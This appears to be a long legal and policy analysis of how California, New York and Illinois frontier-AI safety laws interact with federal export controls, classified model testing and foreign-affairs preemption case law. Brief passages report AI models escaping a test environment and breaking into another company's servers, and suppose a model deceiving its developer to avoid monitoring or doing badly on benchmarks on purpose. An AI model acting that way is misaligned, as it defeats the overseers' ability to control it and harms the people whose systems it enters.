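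The deemed-export rule creates a difficulty that redaction does not always solve. Suppose a Canadian on a work visa analyses incident reports for Cal OES. He can read the statement about the hospital because it contains no controlled technology. If the developer attached working attack code, and Commerce required a licence to release that code to Canadians, someone would have to get the licence before he opened the file.

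Storing the file on a system where he could open it would probably not count as a release, given BIS's position on potential access. Relying on that would still be careless, since he might later open it. Cal OES could store controlled attachments separately and assign them to citizens and green-card holders. Better still, it could tell developers not to send such attachments unless it asks for them.

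The problem is more likely to arise in an audit. An auditor in Illinois will read unredacted documents and may want to see detailed test records. If a member of the audit team is an Indian citizen without a green card, the developer would have to check whether the records contain technology that requires a licence for India. Under an order as broad as June's, the developer would also need a licence before that person could run the model, because Lutnick required one for access by any foreign person.

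Illinois lets developers choose their auditors, so a developer can hire a firm with enough American citizens and green-card holders to do the restricted work. This may cost more and take longer, especially if few firms understand frontier models. Many American companies that handle controlled technology already have this staffing problem. It would become a legal conflict only if no eligible auditor could do the work and Commerce refused a licence.

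Commerce can also solve the problem itself. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted the listed organisations and their foreign employees. A future order could list a state safety office or an approved auditor in the same way, or specify that confidential reports to state agencies do not require a licence. Commerce would keep control over who received sensitive material, and the developer would not have to choose which government to obey.

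### How often would a true conflict arise?

Under current law, federal restrictions should rarely conflict with state disclosure duties. A conflict would require a valid federal restriction on the specific information a state demanded, and a developer that could neither omit that information nor give it to someone federal law allowed to receive it. Published documents hardly ever meet those conditions because of the redaction clauses, and neither does an incident report with only a short description. The most likely exceptions are a federal gag order and an audit that needs controlled records.

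Export orders could become more common. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. Commerce could restrict only models that let an adversary do something it could not already do with other tools, or any model with a sensitive capability. The second approach might cover nearly every frontier model. Even if Commerce required a licence to export every frontier model, a developer could still publish a summary of its tests and report a death to Cal OES. The number of conflicts would depend mainly on how much technical detail the states required.

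New York's office can write rules, and a rule requiring complete test records after every incident would make conflicts more likely than they are under the present law. The state could avoid most conflicts by requiring a summary first and asking for controlled material only when it needed it, with a licence if necessary. For incident reports, California can also accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting standard in place of its own.

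No developer is publicly known to have refused to give a state a required safety disclosure because of export controls. Anthropic had the most obvious opportunity in June. It disputed the basis for the order and called for a clearer federal process, but it did not claim in either of its two June statements that the order excused it from SB 53. This evidence is limited, because the order lasted only 18 days, the reported events probably did not amount to a critical safety incident under California law, and a company's private objections may never become public. Still, this federal restriction on a frontier model produced no known conflict with SB 53, which critics had said would interfere with national security.

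## Classified testing of frontier models and what state regulators can see

A valid state safety law can still be hard to enforce well if the important facts are secret. Suppose American intelligence learns that a terrorist group trying to grow a particular pathogen keeps failing at one step. A model that helps with that step is much more dangerous than one that helps with the others, but the analysts who know which step it is may not tell California regulators. Even with advice from the state's best virologists, the regulators could misjudge the risk.

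The strongest form of the competence argument is that state regulators can't see the results of classified testing. OpenAI's complaint in 2024 was about expertise, which a state can buy. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) adds that the federal government has "orders of magnitude" more regulatory capacity than the states and is the only body that could realistically run high-stakes national-security projects, but he still calls the state laws an important foundation. How much the secrecy matters depends on what federal testers learn, whom they may tell, and which state duties require that knowledge.

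### How federal agencies test a model

CAISI announced its first voluntary testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

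Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The public version may refuse to write attack code, and a tester who saw only the refusal would learn little about what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers can ask questions that would themselves reveal secrets, such as whether the model can find a known weakness in a military system.

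The Energy Department is involved because scientists at its national laboratories, which design and maintain American nuclear weapons, can tell whether a model's answer about bomb design is right. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the department's nuclear security agency on a filter to separate dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The filter was 96 per cent accurate in early tests. It drew on classified expertise, but a company could run it on an ordinary commercial service.

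A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the Energy and Defense Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI. That work could include joint testing and research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

CAISI is a small office. An Associated Press report, published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the office, recently renamed CAISSI to add "superintelligence", had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or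 suppress its findings.

The budget leaves out what the NSA and the laboratories spend, so it greatly understates federal capacity. But a state that gave up its own checks in favor of CAISI's would be relying on an office with no permanent head and uncertain independence.

### How Mythos changed federal policy

The administration began to take this testing more seriously because of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that was very good at finding software flaws. For months beforehand, Bullock writes, the White House had dismissed concerns about AI and national security, and had mainly responded by trying to preempt state safety laws. After the announcement, senior officials began to discuss requiring approval before a model's release, and some compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines before they can be sold.

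Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the White House ruled out mandatory licensing in both a May draft and the final order. The draft would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before public release. Industry representatives said this would slow their products, and the final order cut the period to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

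President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the Director of the NSA decides whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. Agencies were to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests with a threshold, to measure those capabilities.

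The order also told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a voluntary framework for reviewing these models. Under it, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered;
2. give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure;
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

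The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer that planned to give a model to a group of power companies on 1 March 2027 could give federal testers access from 30 January.

Developers may refuse to take part, and the order does not authorise any agency to require a licence. But ten days after the President signed it, Commerce issued its export order against Anthropic, which gave every other developer a reason to cooperate. Later that month, another developer released new models to a small group of partners first because the government asked it to, according to an article by lawyers on Mondaq. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 appeared on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to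 its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, whereas the state laws also cover biological, chemical and nuclear risks. In early August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A day later, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering whether to add open models.

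State regulators have no stated role in this testing. Agencies may share the benchmark's results with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order mentions state authorities only in another part, among the organisations that should get better cyber defences. It neither forbids officials to share the results with a state regulator nor instructs them to.

### The lawsuit over the unpublished framework

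On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. The Next Web reported that the framework was unclassified but not public, and that its benchmarks and thresholds were classified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so they had read federal rules that the legislators who regulate them had not.

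Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a foreign intelligence service that saw the threshold would learn which abilities worry the NSA, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to do badly on them. Neither reason justifies hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the benchmark might need to be classified but told The Daily Signal there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Some critics of regulation also objected, including Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

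On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often litigates over government records, asked four federal agencies for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that there is now "a secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier AI. The group says it wants the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the participants' names and the legal authority for the scheme, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

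On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the records. The agencies had found 30, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a little-known news site's account of the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted. The records include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, a draft executive order from May, and 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

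| Material | Public status | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's cyber benchmark and thresholds | Classified | Developers and researchers may receive assessments |
| Text of the voluntary framework | Withheld in full | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw a draft |
| Names of trusted partners | Withheld in full | The AI companies that received the messages |
| CAISI's test results | CAISI had stopped publishing its reports by August | Developers, and agencies that take part |

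The government relied partly on Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's August statement that the framework was unclassified, unless someone has classified part of it since. The government also cited Exemption 5, which lets an agency withhold internal advice and deliberation from public requests but does not stop the White House from showing a document to Cal OES in confidence.

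Protect Democracy calls the framework a "regime", but companies may ignore it, so it is not regulation in the ordinary sense. The June export order makes the word more plausible, because a company that declines a voluntary review now knows what Commerce can do to it. Outsiders cannot tell how much pressure the terms put on companies without seeing the text.

The secrecy has already affected California's legislature. State senator Josh Becker told the court that lawmakers working on SB 813, the bill on independent AI auditors, could not see the federal framework and so could not decide whether to follow it, add to it or depart from it (*Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*, 2026). Governor Newsom signed the bill eight days after the suit began, while the framework was still unpublished.

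Becker's difficulty is practical, because California can legislate without access to federal plans. The secrecy also makes a preemption claim harder to prove. A developer claiming that SB 813 obstructs the federal framework would have to show a judge what the framework requires and explain how a voluntary arrangement could displace a state law.

### How a state official can learn a secret

The federal government shares classified information with states under Executive Order 13549, which President Obama signed in 2010. A federal agency must sponsor a state official for a clearance, normally no higher than Secret. The agency can approve access to Top Secret material case by case if the official has a demonstrated need for it. A governor can receive classified information without a background investigation but cannot pass that exemption on to staff.

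Federal officials could brief California's governor on a dangerous model and could clear a few people at Cal OES to hear the details. They cannot tell other state officials who lack a clearance, and a federal agency decides who gets one. New York cannot avoid this by hiring a retired NSA analyst, because a federal agency would have to sponsor the analyst again.

Even a state official with a security clearance faces limits. If the NSA classifies its benchmark above Secret, an ordinary state clearance will not give her access to it. She also may not include classified information in a public complaint or discuss it with an uncleared supervisor. She could use a briefing to decide which company to investigate first, but would have to prove any violation with other evidence.

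Fusion centres are the more routine channel. States and cities set up these intelligence offices after the attacks of 11 September 2001 so that local police and federal agencies could pool what they knew about terrorism and crime. There are about 80. The Department of Homeland Security sends staff to many of them and provides secure connections for information up to the Secret level.

Fusion centres have a mixed record. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee reported on 610 draft intelligence reports that the centres had produced over 13 months. The Department of Homeland Security had never published 188 of them, and the subcommittee could identify none that had uncovered a terrorist threat. The department's estimates of how much federal money the centres had received ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. In 2020 hackers released files from more than 200 police departments and fusion centres,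 many of which had used the same web company. The Senate's findings are old and concern terrorism, but they are a reason to doubt that a fusion centre could assess an AI model without new staff.

California has an advantage over New York because Cal OES already works alongside people who handle federal intelligence. It is a partner in the State Threat Assessment Center, the state's main fusion centre. In New York, the State Police run the fusion centre, but AI reports go to DFS, a financial regulator. DFS would have to build its own working relationship with such people or rely on another agency's.

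Neither arrangement guarantees that the employee who opens an AI incident report has a security clearance. The California and New York laws leave staff clearances to the agencies, and a state office that wanted federal test results would also need CAISI's cooperation. The agreements CAISI announced in May were with developers, but a state office could propose a separate agreement with CAISI, perhaps limited to confirming that a test took place and disclosing whether the developer had been told of a serious problem.

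Such a confirmation would be a very short version of the unclassified summaries agencies already produce by removing the sources and technical details from secret reports. A regulator could use a statement like "The model gave a beginner substantial help in making a nerve agent, and the developer was told on 3 May", which would not help anyone make the agent. CAISI can also write for the public, as it did in September 2025 when it published a long evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

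This channel is weak because it depends on federal goodwill. According to América TeVé, Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. A state regulator could do little about such a halt beyond repeating its requests for information.

### Which state duties depend on secrets?

As with promises about weight security, a state can usually check a company's promises about testing without classified information. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, to have two outside scientists review the results, and to delay release if the model scores above 20 per cent on a named test. An investigator can read the score, the scientists' report and the release date. If the model scored 27 per cent and the company released it the next morning, the company broke its promise, and the investigator needs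 no classified knowledge of pathogens to show it.

An investigator can also recognize a thin safety framework without access to classified information. Bullock says that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a document that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand the detail xAI's competitors provide. He blames the statute, which lets a company comply superficially. The power to set minimum standards would help the state address this problem, whereas a security clearance would not.

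Judging whether 20 per cent was a sensible limit is much harder. The answer could depend on which groups want such a weapon, what they already know and where they have failed. A federal tester with that intelligence could reasonably decide that the limit should be 5 per cent, and a state official without it would have little basis for agreeing or disagreeing. SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases would have put California in that position, which the three enacted laws largely avoid.

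But they do not avoid it altogether, because a classified result can be the best proof that a developer has misled the public about catastrophic risk. Suppose a company publishes a summary saying that its model "offers no meaningful help" with biological weapons, but CAISI, testing a version without safeguards in a classified facility, has found that the model corrected a serious mistake in a production method. If the company knew of that result, its statement might be misleading, but California's Attorney General would probably never learn of the result.

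She could still investigate using the company's records, which may contain similar findings that nobody has classified. If they don't, she needs federal help. CAISI could give her an unclassified summary or press the company to correct its statement. If it did neither, the company could leave a false assurance on its website without much fear of the state, so the competence argument is right about this duty.

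A state can check some commitments only in part. If a framework says that CAISI will test every model before release, the state can check whether the company submitted the model but perhaps not what the testers found. Often the state would need only a yes or no from CAISI.

The White House's voluntary scheme may make some state checks easier. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an AI safety accord with the administration. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If a signatory described the audit in its California framework and then cancelled the audit, the state could enforce a commitment the company first made to the federal government.

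### What states may learn before Washington

Federal testers depend on what developers choose to show them. The Congressional Research Service warns that the June scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are narrow. The state duties are mandatory, so a developer that refused a federal review would still have to publish a framework in California and report any critical safety incident to Cal OES. The same duties would apply to a developer that published its model's weights and therefore fell outside the framework Axios described.

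Federal and state regulators also get their information at different times. Federal review under the June order takes place before release, when testers must guess what users will do, while incident reports describe actual events, some of them months later. If a model helped cause a fatal accident at a chemical plant in Ohio, its developer might have to tell Cal OES, even though the plant was outside California. CAISI could not learn of the accident from its earlier tests. California also receives confidential summaries of internal use, which may cover models that never reach a federal tester.

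This advantage is limited because a developer may voluntarily tell federal agencies first, and because the state laws miss some serious events. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because nobody was hurt, the clause on loss of control would not have required a report. Most of what the public knows came from a 37-page report by OpenAI and from outside researchers it invited to investigate, and no government had to declassify anything first.

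A state can receive a report that federal agencies lack, which is the reverse of the usual concern that secrecy keeps states from seeing what federal agencies know. A Cal OES analyst might read that a model deceived its developer to avoid monitoring, while the NSA, which had tested an earlier version, did not know. The analyst could send the report to federal agencies without a security clearance.

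Spies could steal reports from a state office, but the Congressional Research Service raises the same concern about federal systems, which would hold far more sensitive details of models and cyber threats. Excluding the states would remove some targets but leave the most valuable one, and it would make federal agencies more dependent on what developers choose to tell them.

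## Court rulings on state laws that touch foreign affairs

To get SB 53 struck down, a company would need a legal basis, and proving that federal testers know more than Cal OES does would not provide one. The legal doctrine closest to the national-security objection is foreign affairs preemption. No court is publicly known to have applied it to the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws. A judge who had to do so would start with three Supreme Court decisions, one of which struck down a California disclosure law.

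### Oregon's inheritance law

In 1962 an Oregon resident died without a will, leaving heirs in East Germany. Under Oregon law, the state would take the property unless the heirs could prove that their country let Americans inherit on equal terms, that Americans could receive money from estates there, and that the heirs could keep their inheritance "without confiscation" by their own government. Oregon's courts let the heirs have the land, because a 1923 treaty protected that claim, but not the rest of the estate.

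In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Oregon's inheritance law intruded on foreign affairs, without relying on a conflict with any treaty or federal statute. Justice William Douglas, writing for the Court, objected that to decide whether an heir had a real right to the money, probate judges had to assess how a communist government worked and whether its diplomats were telling the truth. Oregon's highest court had given little weight to statements by Czech officials but accepted a certificate from the Polish ambassador, after considering the U.S. government's attitude towards Poland at the time. Judges in other states were blunter, including one in California who replied, "No, I won't send any money to Russia," when asked to hear argument on the law.

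The Court ruled against Oregon's law in *Zschernig* even though the Justice Department had told it that the government did not contend that the law unduly interfered with foreign relations in this case. Justice Potter Stewart answered that the constitutional division of power could not change with "the shifting winds at the State Department". A challenger to a state law can therefore invoke *Zschernig* even if no federal statute, treaty or official protest supports the challenge.

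In *W(h)ither Zschernig?* (2001), Vázquez counted *Zschernig* as the only case in which the Court had struck down a state statute for interfering with the exclusive federal power over foreign relations. In *Clark v. Allen* (1947), summarised by Justia, the Court had upheld a California law that made foreigners' inheritance rights depend on whether their country gave Americans the same rights. Justice Douglas distinguished *Clark* in *Zschernig* because the Court in *Clark* had expected judges only to compare two sets of laws.

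### Massachusetts and Burma

In June 1996 Massachusetts restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business with Burma, then under military rule. An agency could still accept such a company's bid if, for example, every other bid was more than 10 per cent higher. Three months later Congress imposed its own sanctions, which banned most aid to Burma and allowed the President to forbid new American investment there. He could waive any of the federal sanctions if he found that they would harm national security. Congress also told him to develop a joint strategy with other countries.

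In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), all nine justices agreed that the state law was invalid. Justice David Souter, who wrote for seven of them, found three conflicts with the federal statute:

- Congress had given the President control over the pressure on Burma, but he could not lift the Massachusetts sanctions. He therefore had less to offer the regime in return for reform.
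- Congress had exempted contracts for goods and services and left existing investments alone. Massachusetts penalised companies for both.
- Congress had told the President to build a common policy with other countries. Japan, the European Union and a group of south-east Asian states protested against the Massachusetts law, so American diplomats had to spend time defending it.

Massachusetts argued that its law had the same goal as Congress's and that some companies could obey both. Justice Souter wrote that a "common end hardly neutralizes conflicting means". His answer matters for AI because states often defend their AI safety laws by saying that Washington shares their goals.

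The decision in *Crosby* depended on the federal sanctions statute. The American Society of International Law's *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law* notes that Souter avoided the constitutional arguments against the state law. He left open whether Massachusetts could have kept its boycott if Congress had done nothing. A challenger who relies on *Crosby* therefore has to find a federal statute that the state law undermines.

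### California's disclosure law on Holocaust-era insurance

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is the most useful precedent for a challenger, because California had only required companies to disclose information. The facts come from the opinions reproduced by FindLaw. Many European Jews had used life insurance as savings. The Nazi government seized the value of many policies, and after the war insurers often refused to pay on others, claiming they had lapsed or had never existed. Some companies turned survivors away for not having death certificates for relatives murdered in concentration camps.

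After German reunification, Holocaust survivors and their heirs filed class actions in American courts. The United States negotiated a settlement, and in July 2000 President Clinton and Chancellor Schröder signed it as an executive agreement, a commitment a president makes to another country without a Senate vote. The German government and German companies would put 10 billion marks into a compensation fund. In return, the United States would tell American courts that its foreign policy favored the fund as the only remedy, and would use its "best efforts" to persuade states to respect the fund. An international commission formed by insurers, Jewish groups, Israel and American state insurance commissioners would handle the insurance claims.

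California had taken a more forceful approach in 1999. Its Holocaust Victim Insurance Relief Act required every insurer doing business in the state to disclose the policies that it or any related company had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, along with each policy's current status, the holder's address and the beneficiaries' names. California would put this information in a public registry. An insurer that failed to report would lose its licence, so a small California insurer could be shut down because its German parent company would not open its files from the 1930s.

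In November 1999, Deputy Treasury Secretary Stuart Eizenstat wrote to California's governor and insurance commissioner, warning that the law was already damaging the commission's work and might derail the German agreement. The commissioner said he would enforce the law anyway. The federal government later supported the insurers in a Department of Justice brief, *American Ins. Ass'n v. Garamendi*, on whether the disclosure duty intruded on federal power.

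By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that federal policy preempted the law. Souter, again writing for the majority, accepted that none of the executive agreements contained a preemption clause, but found that the law conflicted with the policy behind them. He wrote that California had used "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves". The state threatened to take away European companies' licences, whereas the President had tried to persuade them to pay and disclose voluntarily.

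The disclosure duty undermined the President's approach. Insurers had joined the commission partly to obtain "legal peace", and they had less reason to cooperate if they could still lose a licence in California. The commission respected European privacy laws when it released information, but California required a public list of every policyholder, including those who were not victims of the Holocaust. The German and Swiss governments had protested.

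Souter thought this conflict was enough to decide the case, and added that any doubt would count against California because its interest was weak. The state said it was helping consumers identify unreliable insurers. But the law covered only policies sold in Europe at least 55 years earlier, which told Californians buying car insurance very little about an insurer's reliability. Souter contrasted it with state "blue sky" securities laws, which require disclosures from companies generally. The law's real purpose was to help about 5,600 Holocaust survivors in California, and the President was trying to help all of the roughly 100,000 in the country.

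California also cited a federal statute that leaves insurance regulation largely to the states. Souter replied that Congress had passed it to protect state insurance laws from claims based on interstate commerce, not to let states interfere in diplomacy. Congress had never endorsed the President's approach, but Souter wrote that in foreign policy and national security, "congressional silence is not to be equated with congressional disapproval."

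Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, joined by Justices Stevens, Scalia and Thomas. She stressed that the law "mandates only information disclosure". It did not require insurers to pay any claims, and a survivor who found a relative's name in the registry could have taken a claim to the international commission. No executive agreement mentioned state disclosure laws, and she would not accept letters and testimony from individual officials as a substitute. She also doubted that the federal mechanism was working, since the commission had resolved only 797 of 77,000 claims by November 2001.

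Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, would have required the President to speak clearly about disclosure before a court displaced a state disclosure law. Her position lost, so a state cannot save its AI law merely by pointing out that it concerns information. But the majority needed substantial evidence to find a conflict: signed agreements, a working claims process, foreign protests, and written warnings from a senior official about the specific state law.

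### How far *Garamendi* reaches

The decision allowed an executive-branch policy to displace a state law although neither Congress nor the Senate had voted for the policy. Denning and Ramsey, in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi and Executive Preemption in Foreign Affairs*, call this "executive preemption". If any White House statement about competition with China could override state law, states could lose AI laws such as SB 53 without a vote in Congress.

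The Supreme Court sharply limited the President's power to override state law on foreign-policy grounds in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled in favor of Mexican prisoners whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. To comply with that ruling, President Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to reconsider the prisoners' cases. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind it. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the precedents on executive agreements, including *Garamendi*, applied to a narrow set of circumstances involving the settlement of civil claims with foreign governments or nationals. A presidential order on AI has little to do with settling such claims.

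Carmakers had already tried a broader reading of *Garamendi*, arguing that state limits on greenhouse gases from cars undercut the President's climate diplomacy because he might want to offer American reductions in return for foreign ones. A federal judge in California let the argument go forward in 2006, but he and a judge in Vermont rejected it the following year because the carmakers had not shown a clear conflict with an established foreign policy. The limits applied to cars sold in those states whatever country they came from, and international interest in the subject was not enough to override the limits.

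Courts have rarely relied on *Zschernig*, but it has had more influence in California. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), the federal appeals court for the western states struck down a California law that gave victims of the Armenian genocide more time to sue over old insurance policies, even though there was no executive agreement for the law to conflict with. The court asked whether the state had a serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility, and whether its law intruded on the federal power over foreign affairs. Although the law was labeled as insurance regulation, the court found that its real purpose was to help the victims of a particular foreign atrocity. A judge in California would have to apply the same test to SB 53.

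### State laws aimed at China

In 2023, Montana banned TikTok, which was owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. TikTok and app stores would have faced fines of $10,000 a day for each violation. In the law's preamble, the legislature called China an adversary that wanted to gather information about Montanans. It also objected to videos encouraging children to do dangerous things, such as cooking chicken in cold medicine. The state's lawyers defended the ban as consumer protection, a traditional state responsibility.

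In *Alario v. Knudsen* (2023), Judge Donald Molloy blocked Montana's TikTok ban a month before it was due to take effect. He thought it probably violated the First Amendment and intruded on foreign affairs. He had little doubt from the record that the legislature cared more about China's role in TikTok than about Montana consumers. The law's terms supported him, since the ban would have ended if ByteDance had sold the app to a company outside a "foreign adversary" country. A sale would not have made the app's videos safer for children. Meanwhile, the federal government was reviewing TikTok's ownership through the committee that examines foreign investments for national-security risks.

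Montana appealed. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. That ruling weakens Molloy's free-speech reasoning, since the justices accepted that fear of Chinese data collection could justify a similar restriction. It does not affect his reasoning about foreign affairs, because Congress has powers over foreign commerce and national security that Montana lacks. *Alario* was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, so other courts do not have to follow it.

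Florida's SB 264, a 2023 law on land purchases, was just as openly aimed at foreign countries. It restricts purchases by people and companies linked to China and six other countries. The strictest rules apply to people domiciled in China, who can buy almost no land in Florida unless they are American citizens or green-card holders. Those with a suitable visa can buy one small home away from military bases.

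Several Chinese citizens living in Florida and a property firm sued. A trial judge refused to block the law in August 2023. In February 2024, a panel of the federal appeals court in Atlanta temporarily blocked it for two of the plaintiffs because it thought Florida was probably interfering with the federal system for reviewing foreign investments. In November 2025, another panel of the same court sided with the trial judge by two votes to one. It held that the individual plaintiffs could not challenge the purchase ban because they had made Florida their home and so were not domiciled in China. It found their other claims unlikely to succeed.

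A hostile purpose therefore does not always defeat a state law, at least at this early stage. Florida's law has survived partly because the court found that the purchase ban did not apply to the people who sued. Florida also had a stronger claim to regulate its subject than Montana did. States have always decided who may own land within their borders, and in the 1920s the Supreme Court upheld laws that kept many Asian immigrants from owning it. Those decisions have a shameful history and may not survive a modern challenge, but they gave Florida a tradition to cite, while Montana had no similar tradition of states deciding which country's citizens could own a phone app.

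### What the courts look for

Courts repeatedly consider three questions in these cases. The first is whether the state law conflicts with a federal statute, agreement or settled policy. The second is whether the state has singled out foreign countries, in the law's text or in how officials apply it. The third is whether the law really concerns a traditional state responsibility.

| State law | Federal measure on the same subject | Foreign target | Traditional subject | Outcome |
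|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, inheritance | None that the Court relied on | Communist countries, in practice | Inheritance | Struck down as applied |
| Massachusetts, purchasing | Sanctions statute | Burma | The state's own purchasing | Struck down |
| California, Holocaust-era insurance | Executive agreements | Policies sold in Europe | Insurance, but with a weak link to current customers | Struck down |
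| Montana, TikTok | Review of foreign investment | China | Consumer protection, which the judge doubted | Blocked before it took effect |
| Florida, land | Review of foreign investment | China and six other countries | Land ownership | Mostly in force so far |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Export controls and voluntary testing | None | Public safety | No ruling |

In a footnote to *Garamendi*, Justice Souter suggested that a state that simply takes a position on foreign policy, with no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility, might lose even if its law conflicts with no federal policy. If the state is acting within its traditional role, he suggested, a challenger should have to show a conflict, and the conflict should be clearer the more important the state's interest is. A case against SB 53 would therefore depend largely on whether a judge saw it as a public-safety law or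 as California's own policy on the AI race.

### The case against SB 53 and RAISE

A challenger would probably begin with *Garamendi*. As it did in 1999, California requires companies to disclose information under threat of a penalty, while the President prefers to get it through cooperation. CAISI's tests and the White House review are both voluntary. California cannot defend itself by saying that it shares the federal goal of preventing catastrophes, because the Court rejected that kind of argument in both *Crosby* and *Garamendi*.

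The challenger could also argue that the state duty makes companies less willing to cooperate with federal testing. Suppose CAISI offers to test a model's ability to help with biological weapons. If the result is bad, the developer may have to reflect it in the risk summary that California requires it to publish, or risk making a misleading statement. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to decline the test. The insurers in *Garamendi* had a similar reason to hesitate, because cooperating with the federal scheme did not protect them from the state.

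Another argument against state regulation is that it could weaken the President's position in talks with China. In *Crosby*, the justices worried that Massachusetts had reduced the value of the President's bargaining chips. If American negotiators offered to have developers publish their danger thresholds in exchange for Chinese developers doing the same, Chinese negotiators could reply that California already makes American companies publish theirs.

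A challenger to a state AI law could rely on the Export Control Reform Act. In that statute, Congress gave the executive branch wide discretion to decide which technology foreigners may receive, much as it gave the President control over the Burma sanctions. The June order against Anthropic shows that the Commerce Department is prepared to use that discretion on frontier models. The challenger could argue that Congress wanted one authority to decide how much the world learns about these systems.

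Finally, the challenger could question whether the laws are really about local safety. Foreign intelligence services and terrorist groups may pose some of the gravest threats, and most of the people a catastrophe could harm live outside California. In *Garamendi*, the Supreme Court gave little weight to California's concern for its own Holocaust survivors because most survivors lived elsewhere.

### The states' answer

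The states have a good argument that the purpose of their laws is not to influence foreign affairs. SB 53 and RAISE do not name China or any other foreign country as a target, and their main duties apply to every large frontier developer in their scope. Developers based in San Francisco, London and Hangzhou would have to publish the same kind of framework if each met the thresholds. Changing the nationality of its owners would not exempt a developer from SB 53, whereas Montana's TikTok ban would have ended if the app's Chinese owner had sold it.

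In foreign affairs cases, judges are more concerned with whether a state has singled out a foreign country or its citizens than with whether its law covers only a handful of very large companies. A challenger could argue that such a law is not general, and *Oneok* suggests that this can matter in other preemption cases. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a California tax on multinational companies despite protests from foreign governments and the executive branch's objections to the method of taxation. The tax applied to American and foreign companies alike, and Congress had not forbidden it. A Chinese complaint about SB 53 would be even weaker without support from Congress.

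Souter's comparison with securities law also favors the states. A blue sky law makes companies tell investors about present risks, and SB 53 makes developers tell the public about the risks of models they are releasing now. The insurance law, by contrast, gave Californians information about policies sold in Europe before most Californians were born. A Sacramento hospital deciding whether to connect a model to its records has an obvious use for a summary of the model's dangers. Protecting residents from mass injury is also among the most traditional state responsibilities.

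The challenger would still have to identify the federal policy that the state laws obstruct. CAISI's testing agreements are with companies, most of them American. Unlike the German agreement, they do not commit the United States to anything in its relations with another country. The White House review under Executive Order 14409 likewise concerns what developers show to federal agencies. If every programme that dealt with foreign threats counted as foreign policy, an FBI investigation of a terrorist attack would bar state police from investigating it too.

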